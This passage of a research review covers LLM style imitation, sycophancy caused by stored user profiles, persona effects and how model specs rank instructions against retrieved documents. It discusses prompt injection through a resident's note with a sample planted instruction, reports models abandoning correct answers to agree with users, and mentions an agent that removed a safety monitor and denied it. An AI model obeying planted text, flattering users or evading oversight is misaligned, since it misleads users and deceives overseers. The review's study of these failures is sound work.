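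Reusing favourite phrases is part of a person's style, though, and most of the other models did so less than the customers. On a measure of shared phrasing, the customers' reviews scored 0.33 and GPT-5.2's about 0.15. An instruction not to copy may therefore stop a model from reproducing some of the habits it is supposed to imitate. For most models, the longer prompt changed the distance very little, but it made Grok's imitations clearly worse.

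These figures don't show whether newer models imitate authors better or worse than older ones, because Wang and colleagues used other genres and other verification programs. Models released later in 2026 may do better. Still, five of the six models almost always failed with authors whose writing was unusually consistent.

A newer model can match some of the simpler features. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had GPT-5.2 write comments for Reddit discussions, imitating types of user rather than individuals. With no information about the user, its comments averaged 79 words, against 34 for people. Given a persona with a style profile and five real comments, it averaged 36 words and used "I" and similar words about as often as people did. But its comments were still too civil. On a scale of how uncivil a comment is likely to be, people averaged 0.108 and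 the model 0.035, slightly above its 0.028 without a persona.

### Samples or a description of the style?

That experiment supplied samples and a description together. Sawant tested them separately, using Qwen 3 32B to imitate 50 bloggers. For the description, the model read up to ten of a blogger's posts and wrote a detailed profile. It then wrote a new post with the profile but without access to the earlier posts.

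LUAR scored how similar the new text was to each blogger's real writing. Another model listed five traits of each blogger's style and checked how many appeared in the new text.

| Text compared with the blogger's posts | LUAR similarity | Traits found |
|---|---|---|
| Model's text, summary only | 0.484 | 38% |
| Model's text, with five posts | 0.508 | 43% |
| Model's text, with a style profile | 0.502 | 54% |
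| Real posts by other bloggers | 0.626 | 39% |
| Other real posts by the same blogger | 0.756 | 43% |

On LUAR, the samples and the profile did equally well, and both barely improved on the summary alone. The trait measure is flawed because it favors text written from the profile, which scored higher than even the blogger's own posts. One model reads some posts and lists their striking features to make the profile, and another does the same to make the checklist, so text written to follow the profile naturally matches the checklist. Real bloggers score lower because they don't display all their habits in every post.

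Sawant's examples show what a profile captures about a writer. One blogger looked back on the past year with a list of links to old posts. The version written from the profile opened with "Cheers!!!" and continued with general reflections on how time flies. Another blogger liked to quote religious poems and name the poets. For that blogger, the model made up an anonymous poem and attributed it to an old prayer book.

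A description loses information about the author. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) compares writing samples with model-written style descriptions as aids for identifying who wrote a text. The descriptions were 78% shorter and less effective. The samples in Sawant's test probably also contained more about each blogger than the profile did, but the model made little use of that extra information when writing.

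LUAR is also limited because it was trained only on human writing, so a low score may reflect a text's difference from human writing in general more than its difference from a particular person's. The language model did adjust its writing to each blogger. Two of its texts for the same blogger were more alike than two for different bloggers 92% of the time, although the bloggers' usual topics may account for some of that.

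### What readers notice

Gupta and Ishihara point out that a text may fool its recipient even if it fails a verification program. A text that passes may still look machine-made. In Wang's test, verification programs accepted 95% of GPT-4o's news imitations as the journalist's work, but GPTZero, a program that detects AI writing, classified fewer than one in a thousand as human. Neither kind of program measures other qualities a reader may care about, such as whether the text is pleasant to read.

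*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human and AI imitations of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote the human imitations. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief as the writers, with 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the style and an outline of the content. Readers then saw one human and one AI imitation, unlabelled, beside the original passage and chose the closer match.

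The trained writers, who also served as readers, chose the AI version about 29% of the time (converted from the paper's odds ratio). College-educated general readers chose it about half the time, but their agreement with one another was only 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, compared with 0.58 for the writers. In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), the general readers mostly explained their choices by flow and clarity, while the writers discussed voice and syntax. People who read for clarity may not mind that an imitation is smoother than the original.

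The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The trained writers now chose the AI version 74% of the time, and general readers chose it 80% of the time. Pangram, another detection program, flagged 3% of these imitations as AI writing, compared with 97% of the earlier ones. The median cost was $81 per author.

GPT-4o could imitate these authors, but excerpts and a description in the prompt weren't enough to make it do so. Li and colleagues' training on interviews also improved resemblance, but led to more factual errors. Few private people have written enough for this kind of training, and the resident's two sentences are far too little.

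### The assistant's default voice

The leading explanation for these failures is how companies train language models to be assistants. A base model has learned only to continue text, which it can do in many styles. The company then trains it to follow instructions and give answers that human raters or other models score highly. This training repeatedly rewards a clear, polite, even-tempered style until the model writes that way by default. A few samples in the prompt may not be enough to override a default built into the model's parameters.

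Several writers have described this default from experience. In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern complains of a "grating chatbot style" and blames the training applied to the base model. In Gwern's view, putting 100,000 tokens of Gwern's writing in the prompt doesn't fix it, and GPT-3 in 2020 seemed to have a better grasp of "Gwern" than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026. These are impressions from long use rather than measurements, and Gwern has founded a company to build an alternative.

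In *I finally got ChatGPT to sound like me*, the blogger lsusr describes a similar experience with ChatGPT-4o. A request to write like lsusr, with no samples, produced "10% me and 90% generic drivel". Asking for a version exaggerated to the point of satire came closer, but the result still had no jokes and left nothing for the reader to infer. It also helped to have ChatGPT describe lsusr's style and then write in an exaggerated version of it. lsusr's own descriptions backfired. When lsusr told ChatGPT to be "bold", it overdid the boldness and lost the rest of the style. One reader replied that someone had tried to imitate the reader's voice with assistant models, with embarrassing results, and then reproduced it almost exactly with a base model.

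There is good evidence that models have strong styles of their own. Gupta and Ishihara trained programs to identify which of six models wrote a review, or whether a person did. The programs were right about 87% of the time, even though every model was imitating someone else's writing. In Sawant's test, posts that Qwen wrote for different bloggers had a LUAR similarity of 0.858 to one another, far higher than their similarity to any real blogger.

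Assistant training may cause this, but that is less certain. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) supports the idea. It compares how much models and people vary their style between genres. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human pattern. An assistant version of another model wrote some very different texts in almost the same style.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compares four small base models with their assistant versions and reaches the opposite conclusion. The average divergence from human style rose from 6.85 to 33.27 after assistant training, but no pair showed a statistically significant change. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because most of the rise came from one model and such erratic results could easily hide a real effect.

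*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) shows that the effect of assistant training also differs between companies. It counts em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 per thousand words as a base model and none after Meta's assistant training, while an OpenAI model used 14.03. Assistant training can thus remove a habit as well as strengthen one. Either can be a problem for imitation, because a model that never uses em dashes will fail to write like someone who uses them constantly.

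Training on complete works replaced the default style of a model already trained as an assistant, which fits the explanation. But it also gave the model far more of each author's writing than 20 excerpts, so the result doesn't isolate the cause. A more direct test would give the same samples to a base model and its assistant version, then score both outputs against the author's own writing. None of these studies did that with a large, recent model.

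## Does information about the user change how agreeable and accurate a model is?

Many assistants keep notes about their users. If the resident with the allotments asks such an assistant about the bypass, the model answers as itself, but its prompt may contain the resident's earlier chats or a short profile. Developers add this material to make answers more useful, but it can also encourage sycophancy, which is flattery or excessive agreement with the user.

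In most tests, a short profile of the user makes a model more agreeable, usually more than the full conversation it was drawn from does. The increase ranges from zero to 45 percentage points, depending on the model and on what the researchers count as agreeing too much.

### Two weeks of real chats

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at American colleges replace their usual chatbot for two weeks with a study chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 mini. Students made an average of 90 requests each, on topics including statistics, recipes and stress, and conversations averaged 34,416 tokens.

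The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas that ended in a question such as "Was I wrong?" The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum, where members had judged each asker to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if GPT-4o judged that it didn't suggest the asker had done anything wrong. GPT-4o's verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

Each model answered under four conditions: with no other context, with unrelated synthetic chats, with a student's real history, and with a profile of up to 20 sentences based on that history. The last two columns of the table show the percentage-point change from the no-context rate.

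| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Real history | Profile summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The synthetic chats contained nothing about the student, yet they raised the rate by 5 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini, the real history had a similar effect, so much of that effect may come from having any long conversation in the prompt. Llama's figures are less reliable because it produced gibberish with 38% of the real histories and 55% of the synthetic ones, and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

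The no-context rates also call for some caution because the researchers had ChatGPT shorten the Reddit posts to about 100 words, and the forum's verdict may not fit the short version. In one shortened post, the asker keeps finding a friend's hair in the food and suggests a hairnet, which many people would see nothing wrong with. Still, a profile of the asker shouldn't change a model's verdict much either way, but in three models it did.

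Jain and colleagues also tested for a subtler kind of sycophancy, in which a model slants its explanations towards the user's opinions. Students rated how closely political explanations by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini matched their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding a student's history made no significant difference on average. But when the model could infer the student's politics very accurately, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views. Unlike assuring users that they did nothing wrong, this kind of sycophancy requires information about the user's views.

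### Why would a summary have more effect than the history?

A profile may work more like an instruction than a history does. This is only a hypothesis, but it is plausible because the prompt with the profile also told the model to extract the user's key traits and use them in its response, and the history came with no such instruction. A profile is also short and entirely about the user, while most of a student's history might be code and recipes.

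The history also contains the chatbot's own replies, which a profile leaves out. These replies give the model dozens of examples of an assistant answering this person in an ordinary way, perhaps with some disagreement, and the model may keep answering that way.

Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise mattered more than the information about the user, but they did not test the two separately. Llama 4 Scout doesn't fit the pattern, possibly because it wrote poor profiles.

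Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, came closer to separating the two. They generated conversations in which a simulated user holds a mistaken belief about a question in science, medicine or morals. The model then had to answer that question, with either the whole conversation in its prompt or the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. Their score counts only questions that the model could answer correctly on its own:

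$$\text{sycophancy}=\frac{\text{correct answers that switch to the user's wrong answer}}{\text{all answers that were correct without any context}}$$

These are the results for GPT-5.2 with three memory systems:

| Material in the prompt | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
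| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

On the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% when given the conversation to 40.2% when given Mem0's notes, and Kimi K2.5 reached 69.8%. These questions came from a collection that excludes controversial norms, which weakens the case for respecting the user's moral views here.

Bensal and colleagues also varied the notes and the surrounding prompt separately. Replacing the conversation with notes multiplied the sycophancy rate by an average of 2.38 for science and 1.55 for morals. Changing the prompt's wording multiplied it by 1.84 for science and 1.31 for morals. So the wording matters, as the hypothesis predicts, but losing the original conversation seems to matter more.

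If a resident tells an assistant that a bypass will halve the traffic in town, and the assistant replies that the council's study predicts a much smaller fall, a memory system might save only "User believes the bypass will halve traffic". Mem0 kept an average of 47 tokens from each moral conversation. The simulated assistant's side of the argument had little effect on the sycophancy rate with Mem0's notes, which was 43.7% when the assistant supported the user's mistake and 42.1% when it argued against it. With Zep's notes, the rates were lower, at 24.8% and 15.7%. Mem0's rate fell to 6.9% if the user went on to admit the mistake.

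Accurate notes influenced the model just as much. When the user had been right about a moral question and the model had first been wrong, the stored information led the model to the correct answer 72% to 87% of the time.

### Does it matter whose profile it is?

How much a model agrees with a user mostly doesn't depend on whose profile it has, which suggests that it isn't adapting to the individual. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), 57.8% of sycophantic cases involved questions on which at least three quarters of the profiles had the same effect, and only 5.5% involved questions on which a quarter or fewer did. Jain and colleagues likewise found no significant link between agreement in the dilemmas and the student's gender, the student's politics, or how well the model understood the student's personality.

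*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to draw agreement from a model talking to a particular fictional user. Agreement counted as a failure only if the user's claim needed correction or qualification. Putting the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Conversations with that user also raised it, as did conversations with a different fictional user.

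The 7-point increase is much smaller than the 16 to 45 points in the Reddit dilemmas. Scoring probably explains part of the gap, because Jain and colleagues counted every answer without criticism as sycophantic. The two teams also got different results with impersonal text. A long analytical passage slightly reduced agreement in the 14 models, whereas the unrelated chats increased it, so the kind of text may matter as well as its length.

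Two collections of test cases show problems that can arise with stored notes about a user. *PersistBench* (2026) covers cases in which a model repeats a belief from the notes, flatters the user's self-image, or defers to expertise mentioned in the notes. For example, the model might accept the resident's bad traffic estimate because the notes describe them as a retired engineer. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds false memories. The resident might write "as I said last month, I've read the traffic study", and the model might accept this even though its notes don't mention it.

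Accuracy can suffer even when the user hasn't expressed a view on the question. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that scores on factual questions fell substantially as the user history in the prompt grew longer. In a simulation where models played both teachers and students, the students also learned facts less accurately from personalised teachers. But with any of the three memory systems, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the science and medical questions fell by only about two points, from 87.9%, while its accuracy on the moral questions fell from 94.8% to as low as 55.7%. Models may be easier to sway when they can't check an answer by working it out.

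### The cost of giving the model a persona

Developers often describe the model as well as the user. They might begin a system prompt with "You are a senior transport planner", hoping for a more expert answer.

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real requests in which users had given a model a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and made a second version of each without the role. They added the same checkable requirements to both versions, such as writing exactly eight sentences or avoiding commas. Eight models answered both versions. For five of them, the table shows the share of prompts in which the model met every requirement and a score from 1 to 5 for expert depth.

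| Model | Requirements met, no persona | Requirements met, persona | Expert depth, no persona → persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | 3.24 → 4.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | 3.45 → 3.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | 3.28 → 3.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | 3.26 → 3.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | 1.99 → 2.04 |

Across all eight models, the persona reduced the share by 17 to 30 points. Compliance fell more for requirements about the answer's content than for those about its outer format. A simple program checked the requirements, so this result doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Oddly, every model ended up between 52% and 60%, wherever it had started, possibly because something about the prompts with personas made certain requirements hard for any model to meet.

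The gains are less certain, because a Qwen model judged the answers and the Qwen models improved most. But judges from three other model families also found that personas increased expert depth and made the answers more complete as working documents. The exception among the models tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose answers did not change in depth and became less complete.

Personas also led to more unsupported details, though this increase disappeared when Ji and colleagues controlled for the answers' greater length. In the largest Qwen model's answers, about a third of the unsupported details were statistics and a quarter were names of people or institutions. A council that asks a model to act as a senior transport planner and write a 200-word note may therefore get a more thorough note that exceeds the limit and includes an unsupported traffic figure.

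Whether an expert role improves a model's answer depends on the question. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 questions to GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, with and without expert roles. Choosing a suitable role for each question raised expert depth from 3.64 to 3.92 out of 5 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55, so the overall score barely changed. Roles helped slightly when people wanted advice, particularly about medicine and psychology. The plain prompt did better when people wanted an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation.

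Giving a model an expert role rarely changes its accuracy much on questions with a definite right answer. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models from 2024 on 27 sets of questions in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the sets. Irrelevant details, such as a name or favourite colour for the model, were more harmful and could lower accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst cases.

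Any of these effects may not hold when the prompt is reworded. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effects measured in small open models with one wording often failed to predict those with another.

### Do people prefer a model that knows about them?

A user might accept a little flattery in return for answers that suit them better. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this with 530 people from 52 countries. In 2023 these people had described how they wanted AI to behave and rated many model responses. Two years later they chatted with four models side by side, without knowing which was which:

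| Model | Chosen after the first reply |
|---|---|
| Trained to adapt to each person's own ratings | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% |
| Generic Llama 3.1 | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 with information about the person in the prompt | 17.7% |

People chose the model with their own details in its prompt less often than the generic model. Reply length explains much of this difference. Its first replies averaged 262 characters, against 306 for the generic model and 355 for the trained ones, and people tended to choose longer replies. After adjustment for length, the difference was no longer significant. The kind of information also seems to have mattered. The model's average rating was 52 out of 100 when the prompt contained only demographic facts and 59 when it also included a summary of the person's preferences, about the same as with no personal information. The model tested,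 Llama 3.1, dates from 2024, and a stronger one might make better use of a summary.

Adapting the model to the individual user added little beyond training it on everyone's ratings. Both trained models were more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale. Among replies of equal length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating about 2 points higher on a 100-point scale. Concrete, specific content had a stronger association, at about 5 points.

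Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement in three large collections of human choices, although a common view is that models learn to flatter because people reward flattery. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often strongest where the user was right, but a model trained on such choices could still learn to agree with users more generally.

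Kirk and colleagues showed participants their 2023 descriptions of what they wanted from AI, and 92% agreed that these still held, although the share who used AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%. A profile of someone's general preferences may therefore stay valid for years. However, developers can't easily replace real participants with simulated ones. When GPT-4o played each participant and read the same conversations, it picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

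### Five days of advice

A single session can't show whether people grow closer to a model that remembers them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships once a day for five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of the previous days' conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the control group's had neither.

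Most of the change came from repeated use. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and found it more competent and useful. People noticed the personalisation, but it made no significant difference to any of these, and it didn't make them more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a final test. The study did not measure whether the chatbots became more agreeable.

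On the first day, people in both personalised groups said they were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the control group did. The chatbot that used conversation summaries had none yet, so its prompt differed from the control chatbot's only in its instructions on how to personalise. Those instructions probably explain the result. This is further evidence that such instructions can change an assistant's effect on people without any personal information, though here they made its advice less persuasive.

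People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations revealed more about themselves as the week went on, according to counts from the transcripts. They did not report more intimate conversations than the other groups, so they may not have noticed how much they were sharing.

People in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice during the study. Those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile showed no such decline with friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a profile seems more machine-like than one that recalls earlier conversations, and so is less of a substitute for a person. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show how people's comfort would have changed without one.

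## What happens when instructions and retrieved text disagree?

Models often receive personas, user profiles and letters together, and these sometimes conflict. A council's assistant may be told to sound cheerful but have to answer a letter about a death, or be told to oppose every new road but receive a resident's note supporting one. Sometimes a supplied document also contains an instruction.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that apply to such conflicts. Under both sets of rules, the company, the developer and the user may instruct the model. A document counts as information, and the model should not follow an instruction just because it appears there. OpenAI's newer models follow its rules better than its older models did, but still not always. Text that contains no instructions can also change how a model behaves.

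### Who may instruct the model

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI introduced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In the 27 October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave every instruction one of the levels below, listed from strongest to weakest. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order "fundamentally unchanged".

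| Level | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | A ban on helping with catastrophic harm |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in added messages | Different rules for younger users |
| Developer | The developer's messages, and some defaults in the Spec | "You are a typical resident" |
| User | The user's messages, and some defaults in the Spec | "Rely on the note" |
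| Guideline | The Spec's weakest defaults | The usual tone |
| No authority | Search results and other tool outputs, quoted text, the model's own earlier replies | The resident's note |

OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages, so what most developers call a system prompt belongs at the developer level here. When two instructions conflict, the one at the higher level overrides the other. If both are at the same level, the later message takes precedence.

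Documents have the lowest priority because the people in charge of the task often don't control them. A user may paste in a page without reading it closely, or someone may have altered the page since the user last looked.

Anthropic published its equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), on 21 January 2026. It has "principals" instead of levels. The Decoder explains principals as the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh, and Anthropic names three: itself, the operators who build products on Claude (developers, in OpenAI's terms) and the end users. If a user attaches a letter from someone else, the letter's writer is not a principal. Claude should therefore take into account that the letter contains requests, but act on them only if that serves what its principals want.

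The two companies differ more in method. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out the rules for itself, so most of its document is about factors to weigh. OpenAI relies more on explicit rules and ranks.

However, ranking instructions doesn't settle how a model should treat a statement that isn't an instruction, such as "I would vote for the bypass." The model could adopt that opinion, argue with it or merely report it.

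### A cheerful assistant and a grieving letter

Suppose the developer of the council's assistant has written "You are Sunny, our cheerful helper." A council employee attaches a letter from another resident and asks for a draft reply.

> My husband dug that plot for thirty years. He died in March. Please do not put a road through it.

OpenAI usually treats tone as a guideline, which context alone can change. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. If the developer hadn't specified a persona, the letter would be enough to justify a gentler reply. But the developer has asked for cheerfulness, and the letter can't override that instruction, so the rules, read literally, call for a cheerful answer to a bereaved resident.

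OpenAI also tells the model to follow the spirit of its instructions. A council that wants a cheerful helper presumably wants residents to feel welcome, and jokes about spades would have the opposite effect. The 2026 version supports this reading by making care one of its five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following social norms. A warm, sober reply fits the policy best, and Anthropic's appeal to judgement supports the same reply.

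It is harder to say how much of the Sunny character the reply should keep. It might keep the name but lose the exclamation marks, or drop the character altogether. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules in October 2026, so it now gives less guidance on this. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

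Cheerfulness can also affect the content of a reply. Sunny might assure the writer that the plot is safe when the council hasn't decided. *SpecEval* (2025), a test of whether models follow their makers' published rules, includes a related example in which GPT-4.1 broke a rule about being "rationally optimistic" by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered balanced encouragement. This is one example from two old models, but it shows why a developer should check a cheerful persona for false promises as well as bad taste.

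The audience matters too. If the employee wants one reply for everybody who wrote about the allotments, the reply shouldn't mention the husband's death. Under OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec, according to KIberblick's German article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), information that suits a private answer may not belong in an email or a shared document. In OpenAI's example, a user who has told the model that she is pregnant later asks it to draft a message to colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the pregnancy.

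### A persona with fixed opinions

Suppose the developer has written "You are a resident who opposes every new road", but the prompt also contains the first resident's note, which records a vote for the bypass provided the allotments stay. The user asks, "Would you vote for the bypass?"

The in-character answer is no, which is useful if the council wants to rehearse for a hostile public meeting. If the council takes that answer as the view of the resident who wrote the note, it will be mistaken, because the resident gave a conditional yes.

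OpenAI lets developers and users choose a point of view for the model. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates such choices from the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, which only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI doesn't want hints in the context to shift a model's factual stance. An instruction to oppose roads explicitly sets the character's opinion, but it doesn't tell the model to misreport other people's opinions. So if the user asks what the resident thinks, the model can stay in character and still report the resident's view faithfully: "I'm against it myself, but this resident would vote for it if the allotments stay."

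The harder prompt is "Would you vote for the bypass? Rely on the note." The developer wants the model to oppose roads, and the user wants an answer from the note. If the two can't be reconciled, the developer's instruction takes priority and the answer is no. If the user had written both instructions, the later one would take priority, and the answer would probably be a conditional yes.

OpenAI wants the model to consider the purpose of the whole exchange before resorting to rank. If the purpose is unclear, the model should state its assumption or ask a question. In this case, a reply could give the resident's position and mention that it differs from the character's. Developers can avoid the problem by deciding in advance whether they want the persona for its voice or for its views.

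The vaguer persona from the council's first prompt, a "typical resident of a small English town", raises a different problem. Its developer never specified an opinion about roads, so any opinion has to come from the model's idea of such people. A rule about personal context in the 2026 Model Spec might help. According to KIberblick, preferences that a model infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level, and the model should keep what a user has stated separate from what it has inferred. By the same logic, a user's request for an answer based on the note ought to override a guess about typical residents. However, OpenAI wrote the rule about users' preferences, and it is debatable whether it also covers a character's supposed opinions.

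### A note that contains an instruction

Suppose the resident had ended the note with "Whoever reads this should file it as an official objection unless the allotments are safe." The employee has asked only for a summary.

Under the order of authority, the model should write the summary, include the resident's request, and leave the filing to the employee. The 2025 rules require a model to ignore instructions in quoted text or search results, but only in the sense of not obeying them. Leaving the request out of the summary would be unfaithful, because the employee would not know that the resident wanted to object.

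The employee can change this by adding "and do what the resident asks". OpenAI calls this delegating authority, and it means the model may follow the instruction in the note. The model should still use judgement. In OpenAI's example, a user tells the model to follow the procedures on a company web page that someone has tampered with. The model should notice that the steps would weaken the company's security and ask before taking them.

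A document can also cause trouble without giving instructions. In an example from the 2026 version, an agent has permission to pay bills automatically. If the bank details on a bill have changed, the agent should check with the user before paying, because a mistake would be expensive.

#### Where the text sits in the prompt

A text's authority depends on how it gets into the prompt, which is awkward for developers of RAG systems. If a search tool returns the resident's note, the instruction in it has no authority. If someone pastes the same note into the user's message without quotation marks, the instruction may count as the user's under the 2025 rules. OpenAI describes the user role as a catch-all for data that developers want to give the model, so a retrieved passage could easily end up in a user message.

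The model can still treat part of a message as suspect if it doesn't fit the rest. OpenAI tells it to err on the side of asking before any action with serious consequences when the origin of an instruction is unclear. But the model has to work out from labels, punctuation and meaning where the employee's words end and the resident's begin. Marking retrieved passages clearly makes that easier.

This matters because of prompt injection, in which outsiders plant instructions in documents or web pages, hoping a model will obey them. A model that only writes summaries might produce a misleading one, but an agent that can send messages or change files could do much more damage. OpenAI's 2026 list of risks has a separate category for manipulation by third parties, which in 2025 was one example under "misaligned goals".

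### How well do models follow the order?

OpenAI trains models on tasks in which instructions from different sources conflict and the model has to pick the higher-ranked one. It reports that these models responded better to safety rules in their system prompts and were better at resisting instructions planted in tool outputs. This is good evidence that the ranking can be taught. It doesn't follow that a trained model will handle the grieving letter well, since nobody there is trying to trick it and the conflict is one of tone.

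In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a collection of test scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI's newer models complied more often than its older ones. The company thinks most of this improvement is real, but attributes a small part to testing older models against rules it wrote later. A few examples per rule also can't cover many combinations of persona, document and request. *SpecEval* uses a program to generate new test prompts for each rule and a language model to judge the answers. This gives broader coverage, but the results depend on the judge.

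OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec and gives several reasons. It usually writes the rules up to three months ahead of what its models do. Training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. The company repeated the admission when it published the October 2026 version. Constantin (2026) recalls in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before that publication, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Smaller failures, such as a reply in the wrong tone, are probably much harder to notice.

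Ji and colleagues found that giving models a persona made them miss more of a user's explicit requirements. This suggests that a persona can make a model neglect other instructions even when they don't really conflict with it.

The strength of a persona's effect on a model also varies widely. Zhou and colleagues measured how far changing one attribute of a persona, such as risk tolerance, moved small open models between two fixed answers, and compared versions of the same model before and after training. Depending on the model, the average effect after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its earlier size. The change also varied within models. In OLMo-3, the first stage of assistant training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three types of task.

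These experiments didn't include documents, so they can't show whether a persona would override the resident's note. They suggest that a council should repeat its tests whenever it changes models, because a persona that barely affected the old model's answers might strongly affect the new model's.

### Can a conversation change the model's character?

A developer normally states a persona once, at the start of a conversation. Persona drift happens when the model gradually stops keeping to the persona as the conversation goes on. Under OpenAI's rules this shouldn't happen, because a developer's instruction applies to the fiftieth reply as much as to the first, and the model's own earlier replies have no authority.

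However, those replies soon take up many more tokens than the instruction. Sunny's one-line description is perhaps ten tokens long, which would be about 0.03% of the text in a conversation of average length for Jain and colleagues' study. A token's influence doesn't depend only on how many others there are, but the model would have far more examples of its earlier replies to follow than reminders of the style it was given.

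A persona that a user requests in the chat may even disappear. When a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the product shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know what was removed. This could include an instruction from the first message, and the model would then seem to drift from the instruction because it no longer receives it.

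*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Radmard, 2025) tested how much a model's earlier replies can reveal about its character. Radmard gave a model one of two personas, one that gave good advice and one that gave dangerous advice in a single area, such as medicine, finance or sport. After the model answered some questions in that area, Radmard asked it nonsensical yes-or-no questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami. The two personas differed slightly in how likely they were to answer yes.

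Radmard then picked the questions that best separated the personas and put only those questions and their answers into a fresh conversation. The persona instruction and the advice were gone. To see whether the yeses and noes still had an effect, Radmard measured how probable the model found a set of ready-made good and bad answers. In simplified form, the score is

$$S=\big[\overline{\log p}(\text{good})-\overline{\log p}(\text{bad})\big]_{\text{persona's answers}}-\big[\overline{\log p}(\text{good})-\overline{\log p}(\text{bad})\big]_{\text{random answers}}$$

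where the bar stands for an average over tokens and answers. A negative score means that the yeses and noes made bad advice more likely than random ones did.

With Mistral Small 24B, answers from the dangerous persona lowered the score in every area, including those the persona had never advised on. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were less consistent, and only the answers collected after medical advice had a reliable effect in every area. When Radmard removed the persona instruction but left the dangerous advice in place while collecting Mistral's yes-or-no answers, the effect reversed. Radmard tentatively suggests that the model became defensive after finding bad advice in its own record that it couldn't account for.

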